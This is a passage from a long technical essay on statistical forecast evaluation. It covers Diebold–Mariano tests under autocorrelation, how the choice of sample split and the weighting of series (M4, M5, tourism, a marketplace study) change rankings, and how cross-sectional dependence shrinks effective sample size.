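|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lag included, forecasts equally accurate | 5.5 | 6.9 | 13.4 | 23.7 | 55.6 | 82.7 |
| One lag included, first forecast better | 88.5 | 58.3 | 24.4 | 21.7 | 53.0 | 82.6 |
| All lags included, forecasts equally accurate | 5.1 | 5.6 | 8.3 | 12.8 | 28.4 | 54.5 |
| All lags included, first forecast better | 65.4 | 37.9 | 9.9 | 7.2 | 24.7 | 54.1 |

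As persistence rises, the test first loses power and then starts to reject at random. At 0.85 it declares a difference slightly more often when there is none than when there is one. Strongly dependent differentials drift, so a long spell on one side of zero looks like a steady lead for one method, and the covariances in a short sample greatly understate the drift. Including all lags, with weights that shrink as the lag grows, reduces both false rejections and power. Doubling the sample to 100 forecasts helps only a little at high persistence.

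Coroneo and Iacone found the same difficulty in real data, the 44 quarters of euro-area inflation from 2010 to 2020. One of their benchmarks was a constant forecast of 2%, the central bank's target. One quarter ahead, its mean squared error was 1.418, more than ten times the model's 0.135, and a plot shows the model following inflation much more closely. But inflation stayed below 2% for years, so the constant forecast kept erring in the same direction, and consecutive differentials had a correlation of 0.86.

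If the 44 differentials were independent, their mean of 1.283 and standard deviation of 1.573 would give a statistic of 5.4. The first four autocorrelations (0.86, 0.64, 0.44 and 0.32) alone reduce it to about 2.3, which makes the 44 quarters equivalent to about eight independent ones. Coroneo and Iacone ran nine variants of the test, each estimating the long-run variance differently. Seven rejected equal accuracy at the 5% level, but the variants that allow for the most dependence disagreed with one another. Because autocorrelation lowers the statistic, a good forecast can have more trouble beating a poor benchmark than one nearly as good as itself, which Coroneo and Iacone call a perverse feature of the test.

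Diebold argued that the stationarity assumption is often reasonable because two forecasters share much of their information, so an unforeseen shock raises both losses and cancels in the difference. This holds when both methods make similar errors, but not when one is a fixed 2% forecast with a long run of errors that the better method does not share. Many evaluators include a naive benchmark like this, so they should follow Diebold's advice to plot the loss differentials, inspect their autocorrelations and test them for drift before trusting the statistic.

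### Two hundred days of share returns

A comparison can also be inconclusive because the quantity is barely predictable. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin, 2026) compared 11 neural forecasters on the daily returns of Apple, Amazon, Google, JPMorgan and Meta shares. Six were pretrained on large collections of other series and received no further training, while the other five were trained on each share's history. Every model forecast 20 business days ahead from ten origins, which gave about 200 test days per share. The pretrained models came first in eight of the ten tasks (five shares, with returns calculated in two ways).

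This ranking is much less conclusive than it looks, and Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin themselves conclude that many of its gaps are no larger than the noise in the test window. The long-run standard deviation of the differentials was of the same order as the mean absolute error, so with 200 days a 95% confidence interval extends about $1.96/\sqrt{200}$, or 14%, of the mean absolute error in each direction. On Apple's logarithmic returns, the pretrained model Chronos beat the locally trained iTransformer by 1.4%. If the differentials between these two models varied that much, it would take almost 20,000 trading days, nearly 80 years, to tell them apart. Similar models have less variable differentials, so the true number may be lower.

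They also tested ten of the results against a forecast of zero return, using the correction for short samples, which reduces the statistic by about a tenth here. Two were significant at the 5% level, without correcting for the number of tests. The study's ranking deserves little weight because some of its error figures contradict its scores relative to the zero forecast. On Apple's returns, TimesFM-2.5 has a lower error than Chronos but a worse relative score, although both scores should use the same benchmark.

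### Where to put the split

An evaluator who needs 186 held-out months could take them from a 20-year record, but that would leave only 54 months to estimate the methods before the first forecast. A longer hold-out sample gives the test more power but leaves less data for estimation, which makes the test less fair to the methods.

The split can even determine which method is truly more accurate. Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, use a series that varies randomly around a constant mean $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$. One method always forecasts zero, and the other forecasts the average of the latest $R$ observations. Their expected squared errors are

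$$\sigma^2 + \mu^2 \quad \text{and} \quad \sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{R}.$$

The zero forecast loses accuracy by ignoring the mean, and the average loses accuracy by estimating it. The two are equally accurate when $\mu^2 = \sigma^2/R$. If the mean is a fifth of the standard deviation, they tie at $R = 25$, so the zero forecast is better with 15 observations to learn from and the average is better with 100. Two evaluators who choose estimation samples of different sizes can therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions.

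Estimating a model's parameters from limited data also affects the standard error of tests on its forecast errors, such as a test of whether they average zero. The usual formulas treat the parameters as known. *Regression-Based Tests of Predictive Ability* (West and McCracken, 1995) showed that the resulting inaccuracy disappears when there are few forecasts relative to the number of observations in the estimation sample. In the paper's simulations, even one forecast for every four observations was sometimes too many. Lengthening the hold-out sample to gain power therefore makes the inaccuracy worse.

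No date for splitting the series is clearly right, so a researcher can try several and report the best result. Hansen and Timmermann (2011), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, showed that choosing the split in this way can more than triple the rejection rate of conventional tests. In a 2012 version of the paper, they add that false rejections are most likely when the hold-out sample is short, and that power is greatest when it is long. Their results for share returns and inflation depended critically on the split.

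Rossi and Inoue measured the effect of such a search on simulated series of 200 observations. They varied the number of observations used for each estimation, which also fixes the date of the first forecast. In one case, they used a test at the 5% level to compare two equally accurate models, neither a special case of the other. Trying every window from 30 to 170 observations and keeping the strongest result produced a false difference 17.5% of the time. In two other kinds of test the rate was 19.9% and 25.3%. Trying only five windows gave about 13% to 15%. This is less than the 23% expected from five independent tests, because tests on the same series share much of their data.

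Their remedy is to make the search part of the test. The evaluator computes the statistic for every window between 15% and 85% of the series and takes either the largest absolute value or the average absolute value. Because the largest of many statistics is often large by chance, its 5% threshold is 2.75 instead of 1.96. The threshold for the average is 1.74. In the simulation that gave 17.5% false rejections, the test based on the largest value gave 2.9% and the test based on the average gave 4.1%.

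The remedy also protects against an unlucky split. In another simulation, one model was more accurate for the first 160 of the 200 observations, and the two were equally accurate after that. The ordinary test detected the difference 90% of the time with an estimation window of 20 observations, but 6% of the time with a window of 160, because all the forecasts then came after the advantage had ended. The test based on the largest statistic detected it 65% of the time, and the one based on the average 39%. The ordinary test with the best window would have done better, but a researcher can't know which window that is in advance.

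Rossi and Inoue applied their method to exchange rates, which are hard to forecast better with economic models than with the naive method, known in this field as a random walk. Earlier studies had used estimation windows from under 8 years to 26 years. With a 120-month window, a model based on interest-rate differences beat the random walk significantly for two of eight countries, Canada and Italy. The test based on the largest statistic over all windows found a significant improvement for six countries, while the test based on the average found one only for Canada. The models did best with short windows, as expected if the relationship between interest rates and currencies changes over time. Rossi and Inoue point out that the corrected thresholds allow for the search over windows but not over countries and models.

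### Comparing forecasts and comparing models

Much of this literature uses the Diebold–Mariano approach for a purpose that Diebold did not intend. The original test takes forecast errors as given, whether they come from a survey, a market price, an expert's judgement or software whose workings are secret. Economists following West (1996) and Clark and McCracken (2001) instead wanted to know which of two economic models is better, so they refitted both at successive origins and tested the resulting loss differentials.

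The museum example shows why these are different questions. The naive method is the drift method with a yearly change of zero. If the museum's attendance had no trend, the two models would be identical at the true parameter value, but drift would forecast worse on average because its yearly change would have to be estimated, with some error. When two models coincide under the null hypothesis, the statistic also stops following the normal distribution, because the differentials shrink towards zero as the estimates improve. Researchers then need special thresholds that depend on the models, the estimation scheme and the split.

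Diebold argues that model comparisons should use the whole sample, because holding out data discards information and established full-sample methods have strong theoretical support. In the simplest case, where a linear regression with normal errors is compared with a special case of itself, the standard F-test on full-sample residuals is the most powerful test available. Bayesian statistics compares models by the probability of all the observed data under each one.

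When there are many models, the usual tools are information criteria, which penalise a model for each parameter it estimates. For a linear regression with $k$ parameters, $N$ observations and normal errors, the criteria of Akaike (AIC) and Schwarz (SIC) amount to

$$\text{AIC} = e^{2k/N} \times \text{MSE}, \qquad \text{SIC} = N^{k/N} \times \text{MSE},$$

where MSE is the mean squared residual over the full sample. The researcher picks the model with the lowest value. With eight years of monthly data ($N = 96$), a model with 12 parameters beats one with two only if its mean squared residual is at least 19% lower under AIC, or 38% lower under SIC. Over-fitting therefore has a price, and the researcher does not have to hide any data.

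Diebold accepts that choosing models by their hold-out errors has some theoretical support. If the true model is among the candidates, the procedure finds it in very large samples. SIC does the same with less work and probably does better in small samples, since it uses all the data. Diebold considers it largely false that holding out data is the best protection against over-fitting, partly because a researcher can try many split dates as well as many models.

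Later results strengthened this case. Hansen and Timmermann (2013), in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, proved that a common hold-out test statistic for comparing models equals the difference between two ordinary Wald statistics. Diebold explained on a blog that all the test's power therefore comes from the data after the split, so it must be weaker than a test on the entire sample. Diebold (2017) also welcomed a paper that identifies precisely why choosing models by hold-out errors is inefficient. It shows that bagging, which repeats the procedure on many resampled versions of the data and averages the results, can remove much of the inefficiency.

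### Where full-sample criteria fall short

There are good reasons to hold out data, but they support a narrower use of it than the phrase "the ultimate test of a forecasting model" implies. Many researchers still regard hold-out performance that way. The phrase comes from Stock and Watson (2007), and Hansen and Timmermann quoted it in a 2014 talk.

Information criteria rely on large samples. The museum's degree-seven polynomial has a mean squared residual of zero, and the penalties in both formulas above leave it at zero, so both would choose that polynomial. Holding out a single year would have exposed the overfitting. Diebold concedes that every procedure, including those that use the full sample, is open to data mining when the sample is small.

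The criteria also weigh all parts of the record equally. If a series behaved differently twenty years ago, the model that best describes the whole record may forecast next year poorly. Diebold lists comparing models under structural change as an open problem. This fits the earlier finding of Cerqueira and colleagues that holding out the latest data gives the best estimates of a model's error when a series is not stationary. But changing behaviour undermines the Diebold–Mariano test, which assumes that the expected differential stays constant. If one method was better before a break and the other after it, the average differential over the hold-out sample does not describe either period.

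Diebold sees a role for hold-out forecasts here, as a record of when and why one model did better. It can show, for example, that a model forecasts share returns in recessions but not in expansions, as Rapach, Strauss and Zhou reported in 2010. For economic data, the evaluator should use the figures as published at each forecast date, because statistical offices later revise many series and a forecaster at the time did not have the revised values.

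The forecaster may also care about a horizon or a loss that the criteria don't measure. AIC and SIC for a time-series model normally measure how well it predicts the next value. A shop that orders stock three months ahead and loses money in proportion to the size of its forecast error needs evidence about absolute errors at three months.

Many current methods have no full-sample criterion. Forecasts from surveys or experts have no likelihood to compute. A neural network can have more parameters than the series has observations, in which case the AIC penalty would be a factor of at least $e^2$, or 7.4, even though developers limit over-fitting in other ways, such as stopping the training early. For a network pretrained on other series, even the parameter count is unclear, because the network may contain millions of parameters, none of them estimated from the series at hand.

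In such cases, the evaluator compares complete forecasting methods, including how each one learns and how much data it receives. Giacomini and White showed in 2006 that the Diebold–Mariano statistic remains valid for this comparison if the estimation error does not vanish as the sample grows, for instance because every forecast uses only the latest ten years of data. Coroneo and Iacone set up their inflation comparison in this way. The conclusion then applies to the methods as run with that much data. A different amount can change which method is better, as happens at 25 observations in Rossi and Inoue's example.

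## How errors from many series are averaged

Few single series are long enough to separate two similar methods, so evaluators pool many of them. A pooled score is an average, and every average has weights, whether or not the evaluator chose them on purpose. If $L_i$ is a method's average loss on series $i$, its score over $N$ series is

$$\bar L = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i L_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i = 1.$$

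The weights $w_i$ settle which question the score answers. Four sets are common.

| What counts equally | Weight of one series | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Every held-out point | Its share of all held-out points | The error on a held-out point drawn at random |
| Every series | $1/N$ | The error on a series drawn at random |
| Every data set | An equal share of its data set's weight | The error on a data set drawn at random |
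| Every dollar | Its share of total sales or spending | The error behind a dollar drawn at random |

The right weighting depends on who will use the result. A company that sells forecasting software to thousands of shops, each with one series, has good reason to weight all series equally. A retailer that owns all the shops loses money wherever the errors are large, and should probably weight them by the money involved.

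### How a few large series decide the result

Averaging errors in their original units gives more weight to large series, because they usually have larger errors. Suppose a pool contains 20 museums like the one in the earlier example, where the naive method has an MAE of 5 thousand visitors and drift has 3 thousand. The pool also contains a national museum with five million visitors a year, where the naive method has an MAE of 150 thousand and drift has 210 thousand (invented figures). The average over all 21 museums is 11.9 thousand for the naive method and 12.9 thousand for drift. The naive method has the lower average error, although drift was more accurate at 20 of the 21 museums.

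Squaring the errors makes the imbalance worse, since an error 30 times as large counts 900 times as much. For this reason, five of the 1001 series in the first M-Competition dominated its rankings by RMSE.

Turning the result into a percentage does not help by itself. A common measure for electricity and traffic data, normalised deviation, divides the total absolute error over all series and dates by the total volume:

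$$\text{ND} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_i \sum_t |e_{it}| = \sum_i \frac{V_i}{V}\,\text{ND}_i.$$

Here $e_{it}$ is the forecast error on series $i$ at date $t$, $V_i$ is the volume of series $i$ over the hold-out sample, $V$ is the total volume of all series and $\text{ND}_i$ is the normalised deviation of series $i$ alone. The right-hand side shows that the measure is an average of percentage errors weighted by volume, so the national museum's series would still determine the result of the comparison.

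The two kinds of average can differ widely for the same method. *N-BEATS* (2019) introduced a neural network for forecasting and tested three versions of it on M4's 414 hourly series. Their normalised deviation was between 2.3% and 2.7%, while the average sMAPE was 8.2%. The most likely reason is that the largest series were also the easiest to forecast in percentage terms, though observed values near zero can also inflate sMAPE.

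### What scaling costs

Scaling each series' errors before averaging keeps large series from counting more than small ones. If the national museum's attendance changed by an average of 200 thousand a year in the training period, its MASE is 0.75 for the naive method and 1.05 for drift. The other twenty museums have MASEs of 1.0 for the naive method and 0.6 for drift. The pooled MASE is then 0.99 for the naive method and 0.62 for drift, so drift is clearly more accurate on this measure.

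Whether the drift method should win depends on the user. Compared with the naive method, it reduces the average error by 2,000 visitors at each of twenty museums, 40,000 in total, but increases it by 60,000 at the national museum. A ministry that funds all 21 museums according to attendance would do better with the naive method, and the MASE average does not show this.

Scaling also gives some series more weight than others. Because MASE divides by the average past change, a series that was quiet in the past counts heavily if it then starts to move. A series that used to change by 0.1 a month and is now 10 away from its forecast has a MASE of 100, and adds as much to the total as a hundred series with a MASE of 1. MASE is undefined when the past changes are all zero. In that case Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, set it to zero, which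 gives every method a perfect score on the series.

Long histories cause a less obvious distortion when a series grows by a steady percentage. If a quantity rises 5% a year, the naive forecast for next year is 4.8% too low, however long the record is. But MASE divides the error by the average past change, which includes many small changes from the early years. The MASE of that forecast is 1.6 with 20 years of data and 5.0 with 100 years, so equally good forecasts count about three times as heavily in the longer series.

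Castle and colleagues measured the effect of series length on forecast errors using 10,000 simulated series that resembled M4's yearly data. Theta, a method that extrapolates a dampened trend, had a MASE of 4.00 when each series had 28 observations. When each had 250 observations, of which the method used only the latest 40, the MASE was 23.26. The sMAPE rose only from 16.6 to 17.1. M4's yearly series have between 13 and 835 observations before the cut, so the effect matters in practice.

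One could instead divide a method's error on each series by a simple method's error on the same hold-out sample. These ratios become very large when the simple method is almost exactly right. According to *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, their distribution has an undefined mean and an infinite variance, so averaging over more series may not make the result more stable.

Counting how methods place against each other requires no divisor. The *Leaderboard for univariate time series forecasting* bases its scores on counts over 24,204 combinations of 8,068 series and three error measures. Counts do not reflect the size of each win, so a method that is slightly better on most series and much worse on the rest can come first.

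### M4's arithmetic

The weighting schemes can differ widely, as in the M4 competition. Its 100,000 series fall into six groups by frequency, and the number of held-out points per series depends on the group.

| Frequency | Series | Points per series | Held-out points | Share of series | Share of points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 23,000 | 6 | 138,000 | 23.0% | 10.8% |
| Quarterly | 24,000 | 8 | 192,000 | 24.0% | 15.0% |
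| Monthly | 48,000 | 18 | 864,000 | 48.0% | 67.6% |
| Weekly | 359 | 13 | 4,667 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Daily | 4,227 | 14 | 59,178 | 4.2% | 4.6% |
| Hourly | 414 | 48 | 19,872 | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| All | 100,000 | | 1,277,717 | 100% | 100% |

Monthly series make up 48% of the series and 68% of the held-out points. Yearly series have less than half as much weight in an average over points as in an average over series, because each has only six held-out points.

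The organisers counted series equally. Their official score, the overall weighted average or OWA, compares each method with Naive2, which removes the seasonal pattern, repeats the last value and puts the pattern back. *Forecasting with sktime* (2020) writes the formula out. With bars for averages over all series, it is

$$\text{OWA} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\overline{\text{sMAPE}}}{\overline{\text{sMAPE}}_{\text{Naive2}}} + \frac{\overline{\text{MASE}}}{\overline{\text{MASE}}_{\text{Naive2}}}\right].$$

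Naive2 had an average sMAPE of 13.564 and an average MASE of 1.912. The winner, a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network by Slawek Smyl, had 11.374 and 1.536. Dividing the winner's averages by those of Naive2 gives 0.839 for sMAPE and 0.803 for MASE, and the mean of these two ratios is 0.821. Dividing one average by another avoids the unstable ratios that arise on single series.

Castle and colleagues published errors for each frequency, so readers can recompute the averages with other weights. Card, the method they entered in M4, averages several forecasts based on simple autoregressive models with a dampened trend. THIMA.log, a simpler method they devised later, extends half the past trend and corrects for the latest error. The next table gives the MASE of both methods by frequency.

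| Method | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Weekly | Daily | Hourly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card | 3.26 | 1.16 | 0.93 | 2.30 | 3.28 | 0.80 |
| THIMA.log | 3.05 | 1.17 | 0.97 | 2.55 | 3.23 | 2.50 |

The pooled MASE then depends on what counts equally.

| What counts equally | Card | THIMA.log | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every series | 1.625 | 1.604 | THIMA.log |
| Every held-out point | 1.328 | 1.359 | Card |
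| Every frequency | 1.955 | 2.245 | Card |

THIMA.log is ahead when series count equally because it is better on the 23,000 yearly series. Counting points equally gives more weight to the monthly series, where Card is slightly better, and to the hourly ones, where Card is much better. The forecasts are the same in every row. On sMAPE, Card is ahead whether series or points count equally, and on the official OWA the two methods tie at 0.865.

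Even with equal weights, some series influence the average more than others. The yearly series are 23% of the total but contribute 46% of Card's pooled MASE, because errors in forecasts up to six years ahead are large compared with the typical change from one year to the next. The monthly series are 48% of the total but contribute 27%.

Mallona (2026), in *M4 forecasting competition*, rescored the 25 best entries, giving each frequency equal weight. Under these weights, Maciej Pawlikowski's team came first and the official winner third. One hourly series counts as much as 116 monthly ones, and leaving out the hourly group moved one method by 13 places. Weighting data sets equally makes sense when each represents a kind of problem the user will face, but it means that a few hundred series can decide the ranking.

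Readers can try other weights only if the evaluator publishes the results for each group of series. According to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition*, the official M4 paper gives results by frequency and by subject area as well as for the whole data set.

### When the weights change without notice

Some papers mix weighting schemes. In the main results table of *N-BEATS*, the M4 averages match equal weight per series, but the M3 averages use equal weight per point, following the practice of the M3 competition. Theta, the winner of M3, has a published sMAPE of 13.01, but weighting series equally would give about 12.7 from the same errors.

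The change is larger in the tourism data from a 2011 competition, which contain 1,311 series. *N-BEATS* reports the mean absolute percentage errors of six benchmark methods by frequency. Three of these methods are enough to show the effect, including ForecastPro, a commercial forecasting program.

| Method | Yearly (518 series, 4 points each) | Quarterly (427 series, 8 points) | Monthly (366 series, 24 points) | Average per point | Average per series |
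|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastPro | 26.36 | 15.72 | 19.91 | 19.84 | 21.09 |
| Theta | 23.45 | 16.15 | 22.11 | 20.88 | 20.70 |
| Seasonal naive | 23.61 | 16.46 | 22.56 | 21.25 | 20.99 |

The published average gives every held-out point equal weight. By that average, ForecastPro is the best of the six benchmarks, a full percentage point ahead of Theta, and the seasonal naive method is fifth. When every series has equal weight instead, Theta is first, the seasonal naive method is second and ForecastPro is third. ForecastPro ranks higher in the published average because it is good at monthly forecasts and poor at yearly ones, and monthly series supply 62% of the points but only 28% of the series.

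The evaluator's choice of horizon also affects these weights. *Continuous Horizon Forecasting* (2026) uses the same 1,311 series but forecasts 18 months ahead on the monthly ones and six years ahead on the yearly ones. The monthly share of the points falls from 62% to 50%, even though every point still counts equally.

Within each of twelve levels of aggregation, from total sales down to one item in one store, M5 weighted each series in proportion to its recent dollar sales. The twelve levels counted equally, so the single series of total sales had as much weight as all 30,490 item-store series together.

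### One marketplace scored as a total and by customer

Scoring the forecast of a total is different from taking a weighted average of the errors on its parts, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the total. If the forecast for one museum is 5 thousand visitors too high and the forecast for another is 5 thousand too low, the forecast of their combined attendance is exactly right, but any weighted average of the two absolute errors is 5 thousand.

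Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, measured how much this matters at Field Nation, an online marketplace where businesses hire technicians for on-site work. Their data cover each customer's monthly spending over the 67 months from January 2021 to July 2026. Of 5,779 customers, 1,887 had enough history for the firm's system to forecast their spending at one or more of the test dates.

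The study compared 24 forecasting methods and one textbook reference, the seasonal naive method. The 24 included classical statistical methods, methods for irregular demand, models trained on all customers at once and six pretrained neural networks. They also included the firm's production baseline, which takes the value from the same month of the previous year and adjusts it for recent momentum. Every forecast covered the next six months.

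| | Market total | Individual customers |
|---|---|---|
| Series scored | 1 | 1,887 |
| Forecast origins | 22, one month apart | 8, three months apart |
| Methods compared | 19 | 25 |
| Measure used for ranking | Absolute error as a share of volume | Root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) |
| Rank of the production baseline | 2nd | 23rd |
| Methods significantly better than it | 0 | 19 |
| Methods significantly worse than it | 10 | 4 |
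| Errors pooled in each test | 126 | 66,068 |

(RMSSE works like MASE but uses squared errors, and here the divisor comes from the seasonal naive method.)

The baseline is about as good as any available method on the total, but nearly the worst in the comparison on individual customers. Because the two columns differ in more than the unit, Islam and Mohammed repeated both rankings with the same 19 methods and the same eight origins. The baseline came second on the total and 17th on individual customers. Ranking the total on RMSSE instead moved it to first.

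Customer size does not explain the change either. Large customers have more influence on the total, while the customer ranking counts all customers equally. But when Islam and Mohammed weighted each customer by its average monthly spending, the baseline moved only from 23rd to 20th of 25. They also redrew the customers at random 2,000 times, and the baseline came 23rd in 1,992 of the redraws.

The baseline's rank on the total is less certain, because the total is a single series observed over about two years. The baseline came first or second in the main comparisons, but fifth by RMSSE in a related run with 23 overlapping windows. In all of these results, it still ranked far higher on the total than on customers.

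Both authors work for Field Nation, which approved the publication. The data are proprietary, so outsiders cannot rerun the main comparison. The reversal is unflattering to the firm, since it places the firm's own production method near the bottom. The firm's rule for picking a method for each customer achieves 55% of the improvement that perfect hindsight would allow, but this finding deserves more caution because it flatters the firm. Islam and Mohammed disclose that their first run found this rule worse than doing nothing, because they had divided its errors by a smaller number than they used for the other methods. Scaled errors are comparable only if every method on a series has the same divisor.

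### Why the best method changes with the unit

The same method can be good for a total and bad for its parts. Suppose all customers spend the same amount on average. Their spending follows a shared seasonal pattern that typically takes it 5% above or below the average, plus independent monthly noise with a standard deviation of 30%. One method repeats the value from the same month last year. It gets the season right, but its error includes the noise from both years, so its mean squared error is $2 \times 30^2 = 1800$. Another method forecasts the average of the past twelve months. It misses the season but smooths last year's noise, so its mean squared error is $5^2 + 30^2(1 + 1/12) = 1000$, which makes it much better for a single customer.

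In the sum of $N$ such customers, the noise partly cancels and its variance, relative to the size of the sum, falls to $900/N$. The seasonal pattern does not shrink, because all customers share it. The mean squared errors become

$$\frac{1800}{N} \quad \text{for last year's month, and} \quad 25 + \frac{975}{N} \quad \text{for the average.}$$

The two forecasts have the same mean squared error at 33 customers. Above that number, the value from the same month last year is the better forecast. With 1,000 customers, its mean squared error is 1.8, compared with 26 for the other forecast.

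The marketplace roughly follows this pattern. In a typical month, the market total moves by 7% of its average level and the median customer by 32%. To see where the change happens, Islam and Mohammed divided the 5,779 customers into groups, by size or at random, and ranked 19 methods by their absolute error on the groups' totals as a share of volume.

| Groups | Customers per group | Baseline's rank, groups sorted by size | Baseline's rank, random groups |
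|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,779 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1,156 | 14 | 6 |
| 25 | 231 | 14 | 10 |
| 125 | 46 | 16 | 15 |
| 625 | 9 | 16 | 16 |

The baseline loses its place much sooner than calculated. Groups of 1,156 customers would be large enough if customers were equal and independent, but a few large accounts dominate this marketplace, so adding customers together cancels little noise. When customers are grouped by size, the groups behave very differently from one another, and only 57% of the totals were smooth at five groups. Random grouping gives each group some of the large accounts, which explains why the baseline then loses its place more gradually.

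### The same comparison on public data

The authors then ran their procedure on the M5 data from Walmart. They summed daily sales into 63 complete months and compared a baseline of the same kind with six other simple methods. The baseline ranked first of the seven on the market total and on the ten store totals, but last on 30,449 item-store series, where all six other methods were significantly better. Each test pooled 120 errors for the market total and 1,395,906 for the item-store series.

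With five pretrained networks added, one of them, FlowState, came first at the total level and was significantly better than the baseline, which dropped from first to second of twelve. At the item-store level, the baseline was again last. M5 is public, so the networks may have seen it during training. That would make them look better than they are, but it cannot explain why the simple methods also beat the baseline there.

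A naive method does not always do well at the top of a hierarchy. The leading entries in the M5 competition, which were models trained on the whole hierarchy, beat the benchmarks by the largest margin at the top levels and by only a few percent for individual items. The margins between methods depend on the level at which they are scored, and which method gains from a given level depends on the other methods in the comparison.

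The effect was weaker for Australian tourism data, which cover monthly visitor nights in 304 series by region and purpose of travel. The baseline fell from first of seven methods on the national total to last on the separate series, where only one of the other six was significantly better. These series are already smooth and seasonal, so adding them up cancels little noise.

### A changed question and a changed amount of data

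Moving from the total to the individual customers changes the question and also multiplies the number of errors. The Diebold–Mariano test finds no method better than the baseline on 126 pooled errors, but finds nineteen on 66,068. Islam and Mohammed attribute this difference to the larger number of errors. More errors do make the test more sensitive. If the errors were independent, the smallest significant difference would fall from about 17% of the standard deviation of the loss differentials with 126 errors to 0.8% with 66,068.

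The number of methods significantly better than the baseline rose from zero to nineteen mostly because forecasting individual customers is a different task from forecasting the total. Only one method ranked above the baseline on the total, so there were hardly any better methods to detect, however many errors were tested. The 126 errors were enough to show that ten methods were significantly worse. On individual customers, 22 methods ranked above the baseline, and the best had an RMSSE of 0.806 against the baseline's 1.090.

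To isolate the effect of the amount of data, an evaluator has to keep the question the same and remove series. Islam and Mohammed did this with M5 by drawing random samples of 304 item-store series, a hundredth of the total and the same number as in the tourism data. The baseline came last in every sample, as it had on all the series, but between three and six of the six other methods were significantly better than it, rather than all six every time. The smaller pool therefore made some of the verdicts on individual methods uncertain. Since the baseline still ranked last, the small number of series does not by itself explain the weak tourism result.

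The pooled test can contradict the RMSSE ranking because the two weight errors differently. The ranking gives each customer and origin one scaled score, while the test pools the absolute errors of every forecast month. LightGBM, a model built from decision trees, had an average RMSSE of 0.908 on the marketplace's customers, below the baseline's 1.090, yet the test found it significantly worse than the baseline. A very small p-value from the pooled test therefore does not show which model has the lower average RMSSE.

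The 66,068 errors are also far from independent, since one slow month can affect thousands of customers. The correction that Islam and Mohammed applied to the test handles dependence over time but not between customers. As a check, they averaged the differences between two methods over all customers in each calendar month and ran the test on the 25 monthly averages. All nineteen methods stayed significantly better than the baseline, even with fewer values than the 126 available for the total. The results stayed significant because each average covers many customers, whose individual noise largely cancels, and because the better methods led by wide margins. Islam and Mohammed note that the same check could overturn the result on data with narrower margins.

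## Series that share the same dates: dependence and effective sample size

Reducing the marketplace study's 66,068 errors to 25 monthly averages did not change its conclusions, because the better methods led by wide margins. When methods perform more similarly, the conclusion depends on how much independent evidence the pool contains. Series that cover the same dates go through the same recessions, holidays and heatwaves, so their loss differentials tend to move together. Because of this cross-sectional dependence, thousands of series can provide no more evidence than a few dozen independent ones.

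### How a small correlation shrinks a large pool

Consider one held-out date and $N$ series, where series $i$ has the loss differential $d_i$. Suppose that every differential has variance $s^2$ and that every pair of differentials has correlation $r$. The variance of their sum consists of $N$ variances, each equal to $s^2$, and $N(N-1)$ covariances, each equal to $rs^2$. Dividing by $N^2$ gives the variance of the mean:

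$$\text{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{1}{N^2}\left[Ns^2 + N(N-1)rs^2\right] = \frac{s^2}{N}\left[1+(N-1)r\right].$$

The effective sample size is the number of independent differentials whose mean would be as precise as the actual one. Independent differentials have $r=0$, so the variance of their mean is $s^2$ divided by their number. Equating the two variances gives

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}.$$

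If the differentials of M3's 3,003 series had a correlation of 0.02, the series would be equivalent to $3003/61.04$, or about 49, independent series. With a correlation of 0.01, M4's 100,000 series would be equivalent to about 100. These correlations are only illustrative, and M4's series end on different dates, which should weaken their dependence. The next table gives the effective sample size for other combinations.

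| Number of series | $r = 0.01$ | $r = 0.02$ | $r = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 8.5 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 34 | 9.2 |
| 3,003 | 97 | 49 | 10.0 |
| 100,000 | 99.9 | 50.0 | 10.0 |
| Ceiling, $1/r$ | 100 | 50 | 10 |

The effective sample size cannot exceed $1/r$, however many series the evaluator adds. A shock common to all series produces a correlation of 0.02 when it supplies 2% of each differential's variance. Averaging over more series reduces the other 98%, which is specific to each series, but the common 2% stays in the mean. When pairs of series have different correlations, the formula still holds with their average correlation, as long as the variances are equal.

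An evaluator who ignores the correlation will underestimate the standard error by a factor of $\sqrt{1+(N-1)r}$. For 3,003 series with a correlation of 0.02, this factor is 7.8. A test at the 5% level would then find a significant difference between two equally accurate methods about 80% of the time. For 100,000 series with a correlation of 0.01, the test would find one 95% of the time.

This dependence is hard to detect in data from a single date. A common shock moves all the differentials together, so it shifts their mean but barely changes their spread. The expected sample variance is $s^2(1-r)$, which is only 2% below $s^2$ when $r$ is 0.02. The evaluator has to measure how much the mean varies from one date to another to learn how large the common part is.

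New dates also add evidence that new series cannot. With $r = 0.02$, doubling the pool from 3,003 to 6,006 series on the same date raises the effective sample size only from 49.2 to 49.6, whereas adding a second date with independent shocks doubles it.

### When a common shock cancels

The correlation in these formulas is between loss differentials. Forecast errors can be strongly correlated across series while the differentials are nearly uncorrelated, because a shock that raises both methods' losses equally cancels when the evaluator subtracts one loss from the other.

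Qu, Timmermann and Zhu (2023), in *Comparing Forecasting Performance with Panel Data*, describe this with a factor model, which splits each forecast error into a part due to common shocks and a part specific to the series. In a simplified version with a single shock $f$, the error of method $m$ on series $i$ is

$$e_{im} = \lambda_m f + u_{im}.$$

Here $\lambda_m$ measures how strongly the shock enters the errors of method $m$, and $u_{im}$ is the part specific to the series, which averages zero. With squared error as the loss, the differential between methods A and B is

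$$d_i = (\lambda_A^2-\lambda_B^2)f^2 + 2f(\lambda_A u_{iA} - \lambda_B u_{iB}) + u_{iA}^2 - u_{iB}^2.$$

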